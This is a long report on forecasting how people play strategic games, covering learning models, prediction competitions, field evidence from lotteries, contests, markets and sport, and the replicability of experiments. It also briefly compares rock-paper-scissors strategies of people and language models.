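When people play a game many times, they see what others did and what each action earned, and they adjust. A forecaster can predict each choice from everything that came before it in the session, or predict the whole session before it starts by simulating players who learn from one another's simulated choices. Predicting each choice from the actual history is much easier, partly because people often repeat their previous choice.

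### Learning rules

In reinforcement learning models, people repeat actions that have earned high payoffs, so they need to know only their own past payoffs. In belief learning models, players use their opponents' past actions to estimate what those opponents will do next, and respond to that estimate. Camerer and Ho (1999) combined the two in a single rule, usually called EWA, in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*.

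In EWA each action has an attraction, a number that takes the place of expected payoff in the logit rule. After every round the player updates it:

new N = ρ × N + 1

new attraction = (φ × N × old attraction + w × payoff) / new N

The payoff is what the action earned, or would have earned, against the opponent's actual choice. The weight w is 1 for the action the player took and δ for the others. N measures accumulated experience, and φ and ρ set how fast old attractions and old experience fade, respectively.

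Take the earlier matching-pennies example, where Row gets 4 at Up and Left, 1 at Down and Right, and nothing otherwise. Suppose Row starts out believing that Column plays Left 20% of the time, so both actions have an attraction of 0.8, and that N is 1. Row plays Down and Column plays Left. Row earns nothing, but Up would have earned 4. If φ and ρ are both 0.9, N rises to 1.9, and the result depends on δ:

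| δ | Attraction of Up | Attraction of Down | Chance of Up next (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 0.38 | 74% |
| 1 | 2.48 | 0.38 | 89% |

With δ = 0, Row ignores the missed 4, as in reinforcement learning. With δ = 1, Row behaves exactly like a belief learner, provided that ρ equals φ, so that attractions are averages of past payoffs. A belief learner that gives past rounds a weight of 0.9 would raise the probability it assigns to Left from 20% to (0.9 × 0.2 + 1)/1.9 = 62%. Up would then be worth 4 × 0.62 = 2.48 and Down 0.38. When ρ is 0, attractions are running totals, which can grow much further apart than averages.

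Camerer and Ho fitted the parameters to part of the data from three sets of experiments and used them to predict the rest. Their estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, so people seemed to give the payoffs they would have earned from other choices about half the weight of the payoffs they received. EWA generally predicted play better than either special case, although belief learning was more accurate in some games where one player's gain was the other's loss.

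The estimates of φ lay between 0.8 and 1, but those of ρ ranged from 0 to φ, so someone forecasting a new game would not know which value to use. In *The Economics of Learning Models*, Ho, Camerer and Chong therefore replaced the key parameters with functions of the player's experience, which left only one to estimate. Over seven games, this version predicted behaviour in new games as well as the original did, and reliably better than a one-parameter model of noisy equilibrium.

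### The Selten and Chmura dispute

A simpler approach ignores the path of learning and predicts only how often people choose each action over a long session. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, compared five such predictions. They had 864 students at the University of Bonn play one of twelve games for 200 rounds, in 108 separate groups of eight, with a random opponent from the group each round. Every game had a single equilibrium, in mixed strategies. Two of the five predictions were Nash equilibrium and quantal response equilibrium (QRE) with one λ for all games. The other three were less familiar:

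- In action-sampling equilibrium, players recall seven past choices by opponents and best respond to that sample.
- In payoff-sampling equilibrium, players recall six payoffs from each of their own actions and pick the action with the higher total.
- In impulse balance equilibrium, players feel a pull towards whichever action would have paid more in the last round, and the pulls in the two directions balance out. Payoffs below what the player could have secured count double as losses.

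In the first game, Up pays the row player 10 against Left and 0 against Right, while Down pays 9 and 10, and the column player gains whatever Row loses. Up is better for Row only if Column plays Left more than 10/11 of the time, so a Row player who recalls seven of Column's choices plays Up only if all seven were Left. By the same arithmetic, Column plays Left only if all seven of Row's choices were Down. The shares that satisfy both conditions are 5.7% Up (and so 94.3% Down) and 66.4% Left, since 0.664⁷ = 0.057 and 0.943⁷ = 0.664.

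All five theories predict that players will choose Up between 6% and 9% of the time in this game, and players chose it 8% of the time. The theories differ in their predictions for Left. The last column gives the average of the squared errors that Selten and Chmura published for the twelve games.

| | Left in the first game | Average squared error, all games |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 91% | 0.0320 |
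| QRE, λ = 8.84 | 88% | 0.0276 |
| Action sampling | 66% | 0.0118 |
| Payoff sampling | 65% | 0.0101 |
| Impulse balance | 58% | 0.0096 |
| Observed | 69% | – |

About 0.0059 of each error is unavoidable, because groups playing the same game behaved differently. On these figures, QRE predicted play barely better than Nash equilibrium, and the three newer concepts predicted it much better than either.

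The figures contained mistakes. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in a comment also titled *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, reanalysed the data and found that Nash equilibrium clearly fitted worst and the other four theories fitted about equally well. The published λ was much too high. Their four estimates of λ, from three data sets including this one, did not exceed 3.62. With λ = 1, QRE predicts 63% Left in the first game, and its average squared error over the twelve games, recalculated from the published choice frequencies, falls to about 0.011, in line with the three newer theories.

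Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in a reply also titled *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games*, accepted the corrections but not the conclusion that the four were equal. In their new tests, both sampling theories beat QRE over all the games, though action sampling only at the 10% significance level. No comparison favoured QRE. Impulse balance did better than the sampling theories when the players' payoffs did not sum to a constant, and worse when they did.

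They also disagreed about why impulse balance succeeds. Brunner and colleagues suspected that it succeeds because it counts losses twice, since the other three theories outperformed it on an earlier matching-pennies experiment when they also included loss aversion. Selten and colleagues replied that in their own twelve games, adding loss aversion made both sampling theories worse and made no overall difference to QRE. One game is too little evidence to settle this, and the answer may well differ between games.

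Nash equilibrium ranks last in every version of the analysis, but the order of the other four depends on the games and the statistical test. Impulse balance has one practical advantage, which is that it has no parameter to fit. Brunner and colleagues' four estimates of the best λ ranged from 0 to 3.62, and their estimates of the best number of opponents' actions to sample ranged from 1 to 12, even though all the games were two-by-two. These estimates give a forecaster little basis for choosing either value for a new game.

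### A competition with unknown test data

Erev, Ert and Roth (2010), in *A Choice Prediction Competition for Market Entry Games*, prevented entrants from fitting their models to the test data. They published the results of one experiment, invited anyone to submit a computer program to predict the results of a second, and withheld those results until the competition closed. The second experiment used new players and new games drawn from the same distribution. Erev, Ert and Roth thought that researchers overfit learning data surprisingly easily, which would explain why different studies kept supporting different models.

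In each game, four people decided separately whether to enter a market. With E entrants, each entrant received 10 − k × E plus the result of a gamble that was worth roughly zero on average. Those who stayed out received the result of a smaller gamble. The first experiment had 120 participants at Harvard, who played 50 rounds of each of ten games. They did not know the payoff rule, but after each round they saw what they had earned and what the other choice would have earned.

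People chose the option that had just paid best in 67% of later rounds, but they repeated their last choice in 75%. They also gave too little weight to rare events. In one game, the gamble paid 20 with a probability of 82% and otherwise lost 90. Players would enter 22% of the time in equilibrium, but they entered 63% of the time over the first 25 rounds. A player who recalls only three rounds of this gamble has a 55% chance of remembering no loss.

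The best of the organisers' own models, I-SAW (for inertia, sampling and weighting), is built on these habits. It assumes that players rely on a small sample of past rounds and tend to repeat their previous choice unless recent results surprise them. The winning entry refined I-SAW by limiting players' recall to recent rounds. In an earlier competition on individual gambles, held by Erev and others, models based on a few remembered cases also predicted better than reinforcement learning and belief learning. Both results are unusually clean evidence about prediction, but the test games came from the same narrow family as the training games.

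### Predicting cooperation

In a prisoner's dilemma that may continue after every round, players can reward cooperation and punish defection in later rounds. Theorists have long known under what conditions this makes cooperation an equilibrium. But constant defection is also an equilibrium under those conditions, so the theory does not predict how much people will cooperate.

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024), in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, used a stricter condition than cooperation being an equilibrium. It applies to a player who thinks that half the population always defects and the other half plays "Grim", which means cooperating until someone defects and defecting ever after. With the payoffs from the start of this report (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 if only one defects), Grim does better for this player than constant defection if the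 chance of another round is above 60%. Cooperation is already an equilibrium at 50%. Their key variable, ΔRD, is the chance of another round minus the higher threshold, so it is 0.15 if that chance is 75%.

One dataset combines 161 laboratory sessions from 17 papers, with 2,612 participants and 232,298 choices. In each session, people played many matches under fixed payoffs, with a new partner for each match.

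| Sessions in which | Number | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 20 | 10.5% |
| Cooperation is an equilibrium, but ΔRD is negative | 28 | 18.6% |
| ΔRD is positive | 113 | 53.6% |

In their model, learning affects only the first round of each match. The chance of opening with cooperation is

1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β × ΔRD + e)))

where e starts at zero. After each match, e rises in proportion to the player's total payoff if she opened with cooperation, and falls in proportion to it if she opened with defection. For the rest of a match everyone follows one fixed rule. Two players who have just cooperated keep cooperating, two who have just defected keep defecting, and after a mismatch each cooperates about a third of the time.

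The learning model had six parameters and used no data from the sessions it was predicting. It predicted average cooperation, and how cooperation changed over time, at least as well as every machine-learning method tested. All methods did worse on payoffs and continuation probabilities absent from the training data, but the learning model did best on these. It also did best when predicting the second halves of some sessions from the first halves of others. Making the simulated players differ from one another did not noticeably improve its predictions. Players with identical rules can end up behaving very differently, because some happen to meet cooperative partners early on.

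The same mechanism limits what anyone can forecast. For intermediate values of ΔRD, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated sessions of 10,000 matches and found that 90% of them ended with cooperation rates anywhere between 0% and 79%. If the model is right, chance early in such a session determines how much cooperation it ends with, and an experimenter who runs only two or three sessions may draw the wrong conclusion about the payoffs.

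### Programs that predict rock-paper-scissors

Researchers based the learning models described so far on their own ideas about people. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used a computer search to find models instead. The data came from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices in rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 bots, all with patterns an attentive player could exploit. Seven bots followed a simple rule 90% of the time, such as choosing whatever beats their own last choice. The other eight searched the player's choices for patterns.

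The search used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs and builds on those that score well. Each program was scored on its simplicity and on how accurately it predicted the player's next choice from the game so far. Wang and colleagues ran the search on half the games and tested the resulting programs on the other half, refitting the parameters there by cross-validation.

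AlphaEvolve's best program predicted people significantly better than an extended version of EWA and about as well as a neural network. All three did much better than the Nash forecast of one third for each move. Wang and colleagues chose the best of three runs by its score on the test games, which slightly inflates the program's result, though they treated the other models the same way. The extended EWA model was also at a disadvantage because it learned separately for each of the 81 possible histories of the last two rounds, and in 300 rounds a player meets each history fewer than four times on average. Its worse performance is therefore only weak evidence against attraction learning in general, especially as the winning programs also learn the values of actions from payoffs.

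Wang and colleagues then looked for the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best. For people, it has these parts:

- a table of how well each move has paid, given what both players did in the round before
- a running tally of the opponent's recent moves, with no record of which move follows which
- different learning speeds for results that are better and worse than expected
- a tendency to repeat moves, and noisier choices after a surprising result

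The last item closely resembles what Erev and colleagues saw in the market-entry games, but the two studies differ on missed payoffs. The program for people learns only from the move they made, whereas people in the entry games responded to missed payoffs at least as strongly as to the ones they received. This may be because the entry experiment displayed the missed payoff after every round, while rock-paper-scissors players had to work it out.

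Language models played the same bots in late 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. Their simplest programs do update the values of moves they did not make. They also record which move the opponent tends to play after its previous move, or after its previous two for GPT 5.1. Against a bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors, a tally of its moves shows nearly equal shares, but a record of which move follows which soon reveals the pattern. People can still learn to beat such a bot by trial and error, and in the end they won about as often as the better language models. A fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, kept only a tally and got worse as the game went on.

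Wang and colleagues stress that these programs are hypotheses about behaviour. Many other programs of differing complexity predicted almost equally well. The program for people also describes an average player, so it may not fit any individual closely.

### When experience brings play closer to equilibrium

In an older market-entry game that Erev and colleagues describe, twelve players who did not know the payoff rule reached equilibrium after five rounds. Results in the competition's 40 games matched equilibrium less closely. The table shows the average results for each value of k, which sets how much each extra entrant lowers the payoff.

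| k | Entry in equilibrium | Rounds 1–25 | Rounds 26–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 76% | 80% |
| 3 | 77% | 66% | 68% |
| 4 | 50% | 55% | 52% |
| 5 | 33% | 49% | 44% |
| 6 | 22% | 45% | 41% |
| 7 | 14% | 40% | 36% |

Entry moved towards equilibrium in every row, but only by a few points. The equilibrium forecast was less accurate when the gamble was more variable, probably because lucky or unlucky draws hid the effect of the other entrants. Experience seems to help most when feedback shows clearly which action is better.

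Repetition improves the Nash forecast less when mistakes cost players little. In the traveller's dilemma with a small penalty, average claims were still near the top of the range in the last rounds, because claiming too much cost a player only a few cents. In Selten and Chmura's games, the Nash forecast was more accurate in the second hundred rounds than in the first, but it was still the least accurate of the five forecasts compared.

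When a game has several equilibria, experience can lead players to any of them or to none. Cooperation tended to rise over a session when ΔRD was above 0.15 and to fall when it was negative. When an opponent plays predictably, learning should take people away from equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who plays each move a third of the time can't be exploited, but also can't take advantage of a bot's predictable moves.

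Convergence can also be very slow. If a prisoner's dilemma has a known last round, backward induction leads to defection from the start. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that people instead learn to cooperate up to some round near the end and then defect. With experience the first defection comes earlier, so play moves slowly towards equilibrium. In simulations of learning players, the researchers identified forces that slow this breakdown of cooperation.

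## Evidence from outside the laboratory

In nearly all the experiments described so far, students or online recruits played an unfamiliar game for a few dollars. Outside the laboratory, people may have more at stake, years of practice and time to ask for advice, and those who reason badly may lose money and drop out. These differences should bring play closer to Nash equilibrium. But researchers lose control over what players know, and in most markets they have to estimate the payoffs, often from the same choices they want to explain. Lotteries and newspaper contests largely avoid the problem of estimating payoffs because their rules are public.

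### The Swedish lottery

On 29 January 2007 Svenska Spel, the Swedish state gambling company, launched a lottery called Limbo. Players paid 10 kronor (about one euro) to pick a whole number from 1 to 99,999, and the lowest number that only one player had picked won at least 100,000 kronor. A low number beats a high one, but is more likely to attract other players.

In a version with three players and three numbers, it is an equilibrium for everyone to pick 1 with probability 46.4%, and 2 and 3 with probability 26.8% each. A player who picks 1 wins if neither of the others picks 1, which has a probability of 0.536² ≈ 29%. A player who picks 2 wins if the others both pick 1 or both pick 3, which has a probability of 0.464² + 0.268² ≈ 29%. Picking 3 gives the same chance, so nobody can gain by changing.

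In *Testing Game Theory in the Field* (2011), Robert Östling, Joseph Wang, Eileen Chou and Colin Camerer calculated the equilibrium of the full game, assuming that the number of players varies randomly around the daily average of 53,783 bets. In this equilibrium, lower numbers are always more popular, and almost nobody picks a number above 5,518. Players could hardly have calculated this themselves. The table shows how they played, based on weekly figures from *Learning by Similarity-weighted Imitation in Winner-takes-all Games* (Mohlin, Östling and Wang, 2018). The last row gives the average level of reasoning reported in the online appendix to the 2011 paper.

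| | Week 1 | Week 3 | Week 5 | Week 7 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number | 4,512 | 2,479 | 2,396 | 2,484 | 2,595 |
| Median number | 1,203 | 1,669 | 1,699 | 1,936 | 2,542 |
| Average winning number | 1,159 | 2,212 | 2,720 | 1,982 | 2,595 |
| Overlap with equilibrium | 45% | 65% | 68% | 73% | 87% |
| Fitted τ | 1.80 | 4.17 | 5.02 | 6.12 | – |

The overlap is the share of choices that the equilibrium forecast accounts for. Even if everyone followed the equilibrium, the overlap would be only about 87% because of random variation.

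In the first week, players chose both very low and very high numbers too often. Some of the high numbers came from a computer, which players could let choose for them. That week it drew evenly from 1 to 15,000. Afterwards it drew from a range based on the previous seven days' choices, so its picks also changed with recent play. The data do not separate the computer's picks from people's own, so an unknown part of both the early error and the later improvement does not reflect human reasoning.

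Play came surprisingly close to equilibrium within seven weeks, though a statistical test still rejects equilibrium in the last week. A cognitive hierarchy model with noisy responses fitted better in every week. Its predictions overlapped with the average daily choices by 63% in the first week and 82% in the last, compared with 49% and 76% for equilibrium. This comparison favours the hierarchy model, because Östling and colleagues refitted its two parameters each week, while equilibrium has none. They also tested a version of equilibrium with one parameter, in which people misjudge how many others are playing. This version closed most of the gap by the last week, but the number of players that fitted best was always smaller than the real number.

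Mohlin and colleagues propose that τ rose from 1.8 to 6.1 because players copied winners, which is a simpler explanation than that they learned to reason further. In their model, a winning number and the numbers near it become more attractive the next day. Svenska Spel announced the winning number on television every evening, and the average choice tended to move in the direction the winning number had just moved. The model's squared error was 0.0044, compared with 0.0107 for equilibrium. Much of that advantage came from starting the model with the actual first-day choices, and its error was 0.0083 when it started from uniform choice. The model still shows that a population can approach a complicated equilibrium without anyone thinking about what others will do. Ordinary reinforcement learning could not have produced the change in play, because most players never won anything.

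The real lottery departed from the theory in several ways. For example, players could place up to six bets a day, and there were smaller prizes for coming close. Östling and colleagues therefore ran a version closer to the theory with 152 people in Los Angeles. An average of 26.9 people played in each round. Each player chose one number from 1 to 99 for a chance to win $7, and afterwards learned only the winning number. The overlap between their choices and the equilibrium rose from 63% in the first seven rounds to 73% in the last seven. Even if everyone had played the equilibrium, random variation would have limited the overlap to about 74%.

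The laboratory version also partly tests whether τ carries over from one setting to another. Xu, Cheng and Chen (2023) report in *Improving Quantal Cognitive Hierarchy Model Through Iterative Population Learning* that the laboratory data were too few to estimate τ, so Östling and colleagues used the lottery's value for the corresponding week and fitted only the precision. The lottery values fitted better than τ = 1.5 in six of the seven blocks of rounds. But Xu and colleagues also measured how far the predicted numbers would have to move to match the observed ones. On this measure, equilibrium was closer than this hierarchy model in the first two blocks (3.4 against 5.0, then 1.2 against 1.8), where limited reasoning ought to matter most.

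Svenska Spel withdrew Limbo on 24 March 2007. The Local's *Game stopped after cheat allegations* reported that organised groups had been betting together, which the rules forbade. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Learning to play* points out that winning numbers usually lay between 1,000 and 3,500, so a group could cover that range for 25,000 kronor and be almost certain of winning the 100,000-kronor prize. The equilibrium forecast assumes that nobody coordinates, and the operator of a national lottery cannot keep players apart as an experimenter can.

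### Newspaper guessing contests

In 1997 three publications invited their readers to play Nagel's guessing game, in which the target was two thirds of the average. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) analysed the entries.

| | Financial Times | Expansión (Spain) | Spektrum der Wissenschaft (Germany) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1,476 | 3,696 | 2,728 |
| Prize | Two flights to New York or Chicago | 100,000 pesetas (about $800) | 1,000 marks (about $600) |
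| Time allowed | 13 days | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Average | 18.9 | 25.5 | 22.1 |
| Winning number | 13 | 17.0 | 14.7 |

All three averages are well below the 36.7 in Nagel's laboratory groups and the 33.5 that a cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5 predicts. To match the newspaper averages, the model would need a τ of just under 3 for Expansión, a little over 3 for Spektrum and about 4 for the Financial Times.

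A single average does not show how the guesses are distributed, however. Nagel and colleagues modelled the guesses as a mixture of random choices and clusters, and mostly estimated the clusters' positions from the data. Among newspaper readers, the clusters were centred on 33.5, 22.9 and 13.5, close to the 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 expected at levels 1, 2 and 3. The last group in the table below consists mostly of economists and game theorists, with some students of game theory.

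| Share of guesses | Students in the laboratory | Newspaper readers | People trained in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34% | 27% | 11% |
| Level 1 | 38% | 11% | 17% |
| Level 2 | 18% | 23% | 10% |
| Level 3 | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| At or near equilibrium | 0% | 27% | 55% |

The positions of the clusters are therefore a good forecast for very different groups of people, but their sizes are not. No Poisson distribution of levels produces a peak at level 2 and another at equilibrium with little in between. Readers who got beyond two or three steps seem to have reasoned all the way to equilibrium, and Nagel and colleagues found no written comment from anyone who stopped at four steps.

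Spektrum readers who tried the contest on other people before entering tended to guess closer to the winning number, 14.7, than readers who worked out the equilibrium. Nagel and colleagues looked at 50 comments from readers who had worked it out. Of these readers, 21 guessed 1 or less, and the average guess of all 50 was 6. They had expected too much of the other readers. Another 21 readers reported running the contest on friends, relatives or school classes first, and about half of them guessed between 12 and 17, compared with 14% of all readers. One tried it on 150 people in an internet newsgroup, found a winning number of 14.8 there, and entered 14.2.

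The reason readers guessed lower than students is less clear. Nagel and colleagues think extra time played some part, but results from students at their own university in Barcelona provide little support for this. The mixture model places 14% of those who answered in class near the equilibrium, and only 7% of those who took the question home for a week. Selection is a likelier cause, since the readers had chosen to enter a numerical puzzle in a business newspaper or science magazine. The Financial Times also printed an example in which 20 was the winning number, and its readers made far fewer guesses above 50 than the other readers did.

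### Entry into local telephone markets

Companies in a real market have no published payoff table. In *Who thinks about the competition?*, Goldfarb and Xiao (2010) studied American telephone companies after a 1996 law opened local service to competition. They used data on 234 medium-sized cities in 1998, when companies began to enter in significant numbers. On average, 25 companies were licensed to operate in a city, and two did. Companies wanted to avoid crowded cities but had to commit before they knew where rivals would go, much as in laboratory market-entry games.

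Goldfarb and Xiao assumed that a company's profit depends on the city's population, income and businesses, on the number of competitors, and on random factors. A level-0 company in their model considers the city's customers and ignores its rivals, rather than choosing at random, so it tends to enter attractive cities. A level-1 company expects all the others to do that and tends to stay away, while companies at higher levels fall in between. Goldfarb and Xiao inferred that many companies were at levels 0 and 1 when similar companies made very different decisions about the same city, and that levels were higher when their decisions were alike.

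The average τ was 2.59, which implies that 7.5% of companies were at level 0 and 19% at level 1. Each company's τ depended on its own characteristics and those of its chief executive. Going from one year of experience to five raised τ by 26%, and a degree in economics or business raised it by about 40% for a manager with little experience. Companies with a higher estimated τ were more likely to survive until 2002, and those that survived had higher revenue. These results test the estimates on later data, but they measure business success rather than the companies' choices.

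The estimates require managers' education and experience to affect profit only through their guesses about competitors. Goldfarb and Xiao call this a strong assumption and offer two checks. If able managers ran their companies better, those companies should have survived more often than others that entered similar cities with as many competitors, but they did not. If able managers were better at spotting demand, their choices should have responded differently to population or income, but there was no consistent pattern, and their choices differed instead in how they responded to the number of competitors.

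These checks make the explanation plausible, but they do not show that τ measures reasoning. Subsidiaries of larger telecommunications companies had a lower τ even though their managers had more experience than other managers. Goldfarb and Xiao suspect that those managers had less reason to be careful because the parent company would cover their losses. The model does not distinguish managers who could not anticipate rivals from managers who could but did not bother to.

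By 2002, after many companies had failed, the average τ had risen to 4.35. Companies could by then see where their rivals were, so a model of simultaneous decisions fits less well. As in the lottery, a higher τ may reflect better information rather than more steps of reasoning. The estimate of 2.59 is not directly comparable with laboratory estimates, because level 0 is defined differently here.

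An earlier study by Goldfarb and Botao Yang applied a similar model to internet providers deciding whether to adopt faster modems. Providers with a higher estimated level were more likely to be in business ten years later. In simulations, more strategic providers adopted the modems more slowly because they expected more competition.

### Electricity bids and unreviewed films

Payoffs are easier to estimate in the Texas electricity market, where producers submit schedules of how much extra power they will supply at each price. Researchers know what fuel costs and how efficiently each plant burns it, so they can calculate which bids would have been most profitable. Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller made this calculation and found, as Goldfarb and Xiao report, that older and more experienced firms bid closer to equilibrium. Many small producers asked so much for extra power that they sold little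 of it, even when selling more would have been profitable.

Hortaçsu, Puller and colleagues later built a cognitive hierarchy into a model of bidding. They estimated that larger firms, and firms with better-educated managers, reasoned at higher levels. Market power cannot easily explain the small firms' bids, because withholding electricity is profitable only for a firm large enough to raise the market price. It is harder to rule out that good traders would cost a small firm more than they would earn it. In that case, a low level would reflect how much the firm had invested in bidding rather than its managers' ability to reason.

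The difference matters for competition policy. In this model, a merger that puts a small firm's plants under a more sophisticated bidder can lower the cost of producing electricity. Economists usually expect a merger to make a market less efficient, because it gives the merged firm more power over prices.

Film studios play a different kind of game when they decide whether to show a film to critics before it opens. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and studios hide every film below 50. Moviegoers who understand this will expect an unreviewed film to have a quality of about 25. A studio with a film worth 45 should then show it to critics. That lowers the average quality of the films still hidden, so the studio with the next best film should show it too. If this reasoning is repeated, only the very worst films open without reviews, and hiding them gains nothing.

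Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied widely released American films from 2000 to 2009. Films that opened without reviews earned 20 to 30% more at the domestic box office than comparable films that critics had seen. They argue that some moviegoers overestimate these films because they do not ask why there are no reviews. They compared films of similar quality, using the ratings critics gave after the opening, and controlled for differences such as budget and genre. The advantage did not carry over to foreign cinemas or home video, where reviews were available by the time people chose. This is the strongest evidence that the result was not due to a hidden difference between the films.

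A cognitive hierarchy model fitted these data better than an equilibrium model did, and its estimate of moviegoers' level of reasoning was close to that for people in experiments. If hiding a bad film from critics raises its revenue by a fifth or more, studios should do it often, yet they showed critics most of their films, and it remains unclear why. They may have overestimated how well their customers reasoned, or had reasons outside the model, such as keeping on good terms with critics.

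### Serves and penalty kicks

Equilibrium predictions have matched play most closely in professional sport. A tennis server chooses left or right and the receiver tries to guess which, so the game resembles matching pennies. In a mixed equilibrium, the server wins equally often with either serve. Researchers can check this without knowing the payoffs, which avoids the main weakness of the market studies.

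Mark Walker and John Wooders used ten important tennis matches to test the prediction that servers win equally often serving left and right. They treated each server's points from each side of the court as a separate game, which made 40 games, and the two win rates differed significantly in only one. But players switched between left and right more often than a random sequence would. The test of win rates was also weak. With 40 serves in each direction, it would detect a true difference between winning 60% and 70% of points only about one time in six. Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Wooders later overcame this weakness by using nearly half a million serves. Men's win rates were very close to the prediction, women's somewhat less so, and higher-ranked players came closer to it than lower-ranked ones.

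Game theory can predict how often players choose each side in football penalty kicks. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta collected 1,417 kicks, and the table shows how often the kickers scored. A right-footed kicker's stronger side is the left.

| | Goalkeeper goes to the weaker side | Goalkeeper goes to the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kick to the weaker side** | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| **Kick to the stronger side** | 92.9% | 69.9% |

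In equilibrium, goalkeepers go to the weaker side 42.0% of the time, because kickers then score 79.6% of the time whichever side they choose. Goalkeepers actually went there 42.3% of the time. Kickers send 38.5% of their kicks to the weaker side in equilibrium, and they actually sent 40.0% there.

Few forecasts in this field are as accurate, but the scoring rates and the choices come from the same kicks. If kickers score equally often on both sides, goalkeepers must be mixing in the equilibrium proportions, so the two findings are equivalent. These results also do not count against quantal response, which makes nearly the same prediction when precision is high. Professional footballers have large rewards, long practice and opponents who study their habits, and a predictable kicker would probably not keep the job for long.

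### Professionals in laboratory games

If practice in sport teaches people to randomise well, professionals should also play mixed equilibria in the laboratory. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that Spanish professional footballers came very close to equilibrium in a card game with the same structure as a penalty kick, while students did not.

Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley could not reproduce this in 2010. They tested American professional footballers, bridge professionals and world-class poker players alongside students, and none of the four groups generally played close to equilibrium. They also had professionals play against preprogrammed computers and asked them afterwards about their choices. They concluded that the professionals had most likely been unable to transfer their skill from a familiar setting to an unfamiliar one.

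Wooders reanalysed the Spanish data in the same year and found that they supported equilibrium less than they had seemed to. The professionals' overall frequencies matched equilibrium, but individual players who used an action too often in the first half of the session tended to use it too rarely in the second, as if correcting themselves. By this and two other measures, the students' play was closer to equilibrium than the professionals'. Forecasters therefore have little reason to expect someone who randomises well on the pitch to play equilibrium in an abstract game, even one with the same payoffs.

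## How far the experimental data can be trusted

Every test of a behavioural model takes the recorded choices at face value, and there are several reasons to be careful about that. A result may not replicate. It may hold for students playing for small sums, but not for other people or when more is at stake. Players may also want something other than the money on offer, in which case the experiment does not measure what the model assumes. Researchers who recruit online now also have to ask whether an answer came from a person.

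### Repeating the experiments

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments that two leading economics journals published between 2011 and 2014. They picked one main result from each, posted their plans in advance and recruited enough people to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Eleven of the results (61%) replicated, and the average effect was 66% of the original size. Economists who bet on the outcomes beforehand expected 75% to replicate. In a similar project in psychology, 36% of results replicated.

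Six of the 18 experiments used standard strategic games. The table's last column is based on effect sizes in *Assessing replicability with the sceptical p-value* (2022) and is rounded to the nearest 5%.

| Game | Result tested | Recurred? | Effect relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | People cooperate more in continuous time than in eight separate periods | Yes | 70% |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma with accidental moves | People cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium | Yes | 110% |
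| Coordination game | Trading in an asset market beforehand lowers output | Yes | 90% |
| Hidden-information game | Messages help players reach an outcome that is better for both | Yes | 95% |
| Game with costly punishment and imperfect monitoring | Allowing punishment lowers net earnings | Yes | 75% |
| Minimum-effort game | People make more effort with members of their own group | No | 20% |

In eight more experiments, such as those on markets and labour contracts, people's earnings also depended on one another's choices, and six of the eight results replicated. The other four experiments studied individual decisions, such as the price at which someone would sell a mug, and none of their results replicated. Eighteen studies are too few to show that games replicate better than other experiments, but these results don't suggest that games replicate worse.

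A failed replication does not prove that there was no effect. Journals favour significant results, so published effects tend to be too large. A replication planned around an inflated effect has too few participants. If all 18 effects were real but only 66% as large as reported, replications of this design would succeed about 60% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. Inflation can't be the whole explanation, though, because four of the effects were close to zero in the replications.

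The result in the minimum-effort game may have failed to replicate because the replicators changed how players received the instructions. The original experimenters, Roy Chen and Yan Chen, read the instructions aloud, so each player knew that the others had heard them too. The replicators had players read the instructions on their own screens. Further sessions at two universities in Singapore tried both procedures. In the pooled data, playing with one's own group raised effort by 18 points, on a scale from 110 to 170, when the experimenter read the instructions aloud. When players read the instructions themselves, it raised effort by 7 points, which could be chance. But at one of the universities the procedure made little difference, with effects of 10 and 8 points, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

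The replication project provides little direct information about the reliability of the best-known evidence for behavioural models. It covered only experiments that compared groups of people in different conditions. It excluded experiments that compare play with a theoretical prediction and those, like Goeree and Holt's, in which the same people play both versions of a game. None of its 18 experiments used a one-shot guessing or matrix game.

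The evidence for those games is more piecemeal. The clusters Nagel found at levels 1 and 2 appeared again among newspaper readers. Level-1 reasoning predicted play in Fudenberg and Liang's 86 laboratory games almost as well when people played them online as it had in the laboratory. The finding that individual players' levels are stable held up less well when Georganas and colleagues reran some of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games.

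Doubts about replication therefore matter most for small differences, such as those between quantal response equilibrium (QRE) and its closest rivals in Selten and Chmura's games, and much less for large ones. In the matching pennies game with the 320-cent prize, for example, 24 of 25 Row players chose Top. A 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 80% to almost 100%, far above the 50% that Nash equilibrium predicts.

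### Other people and higher stakes

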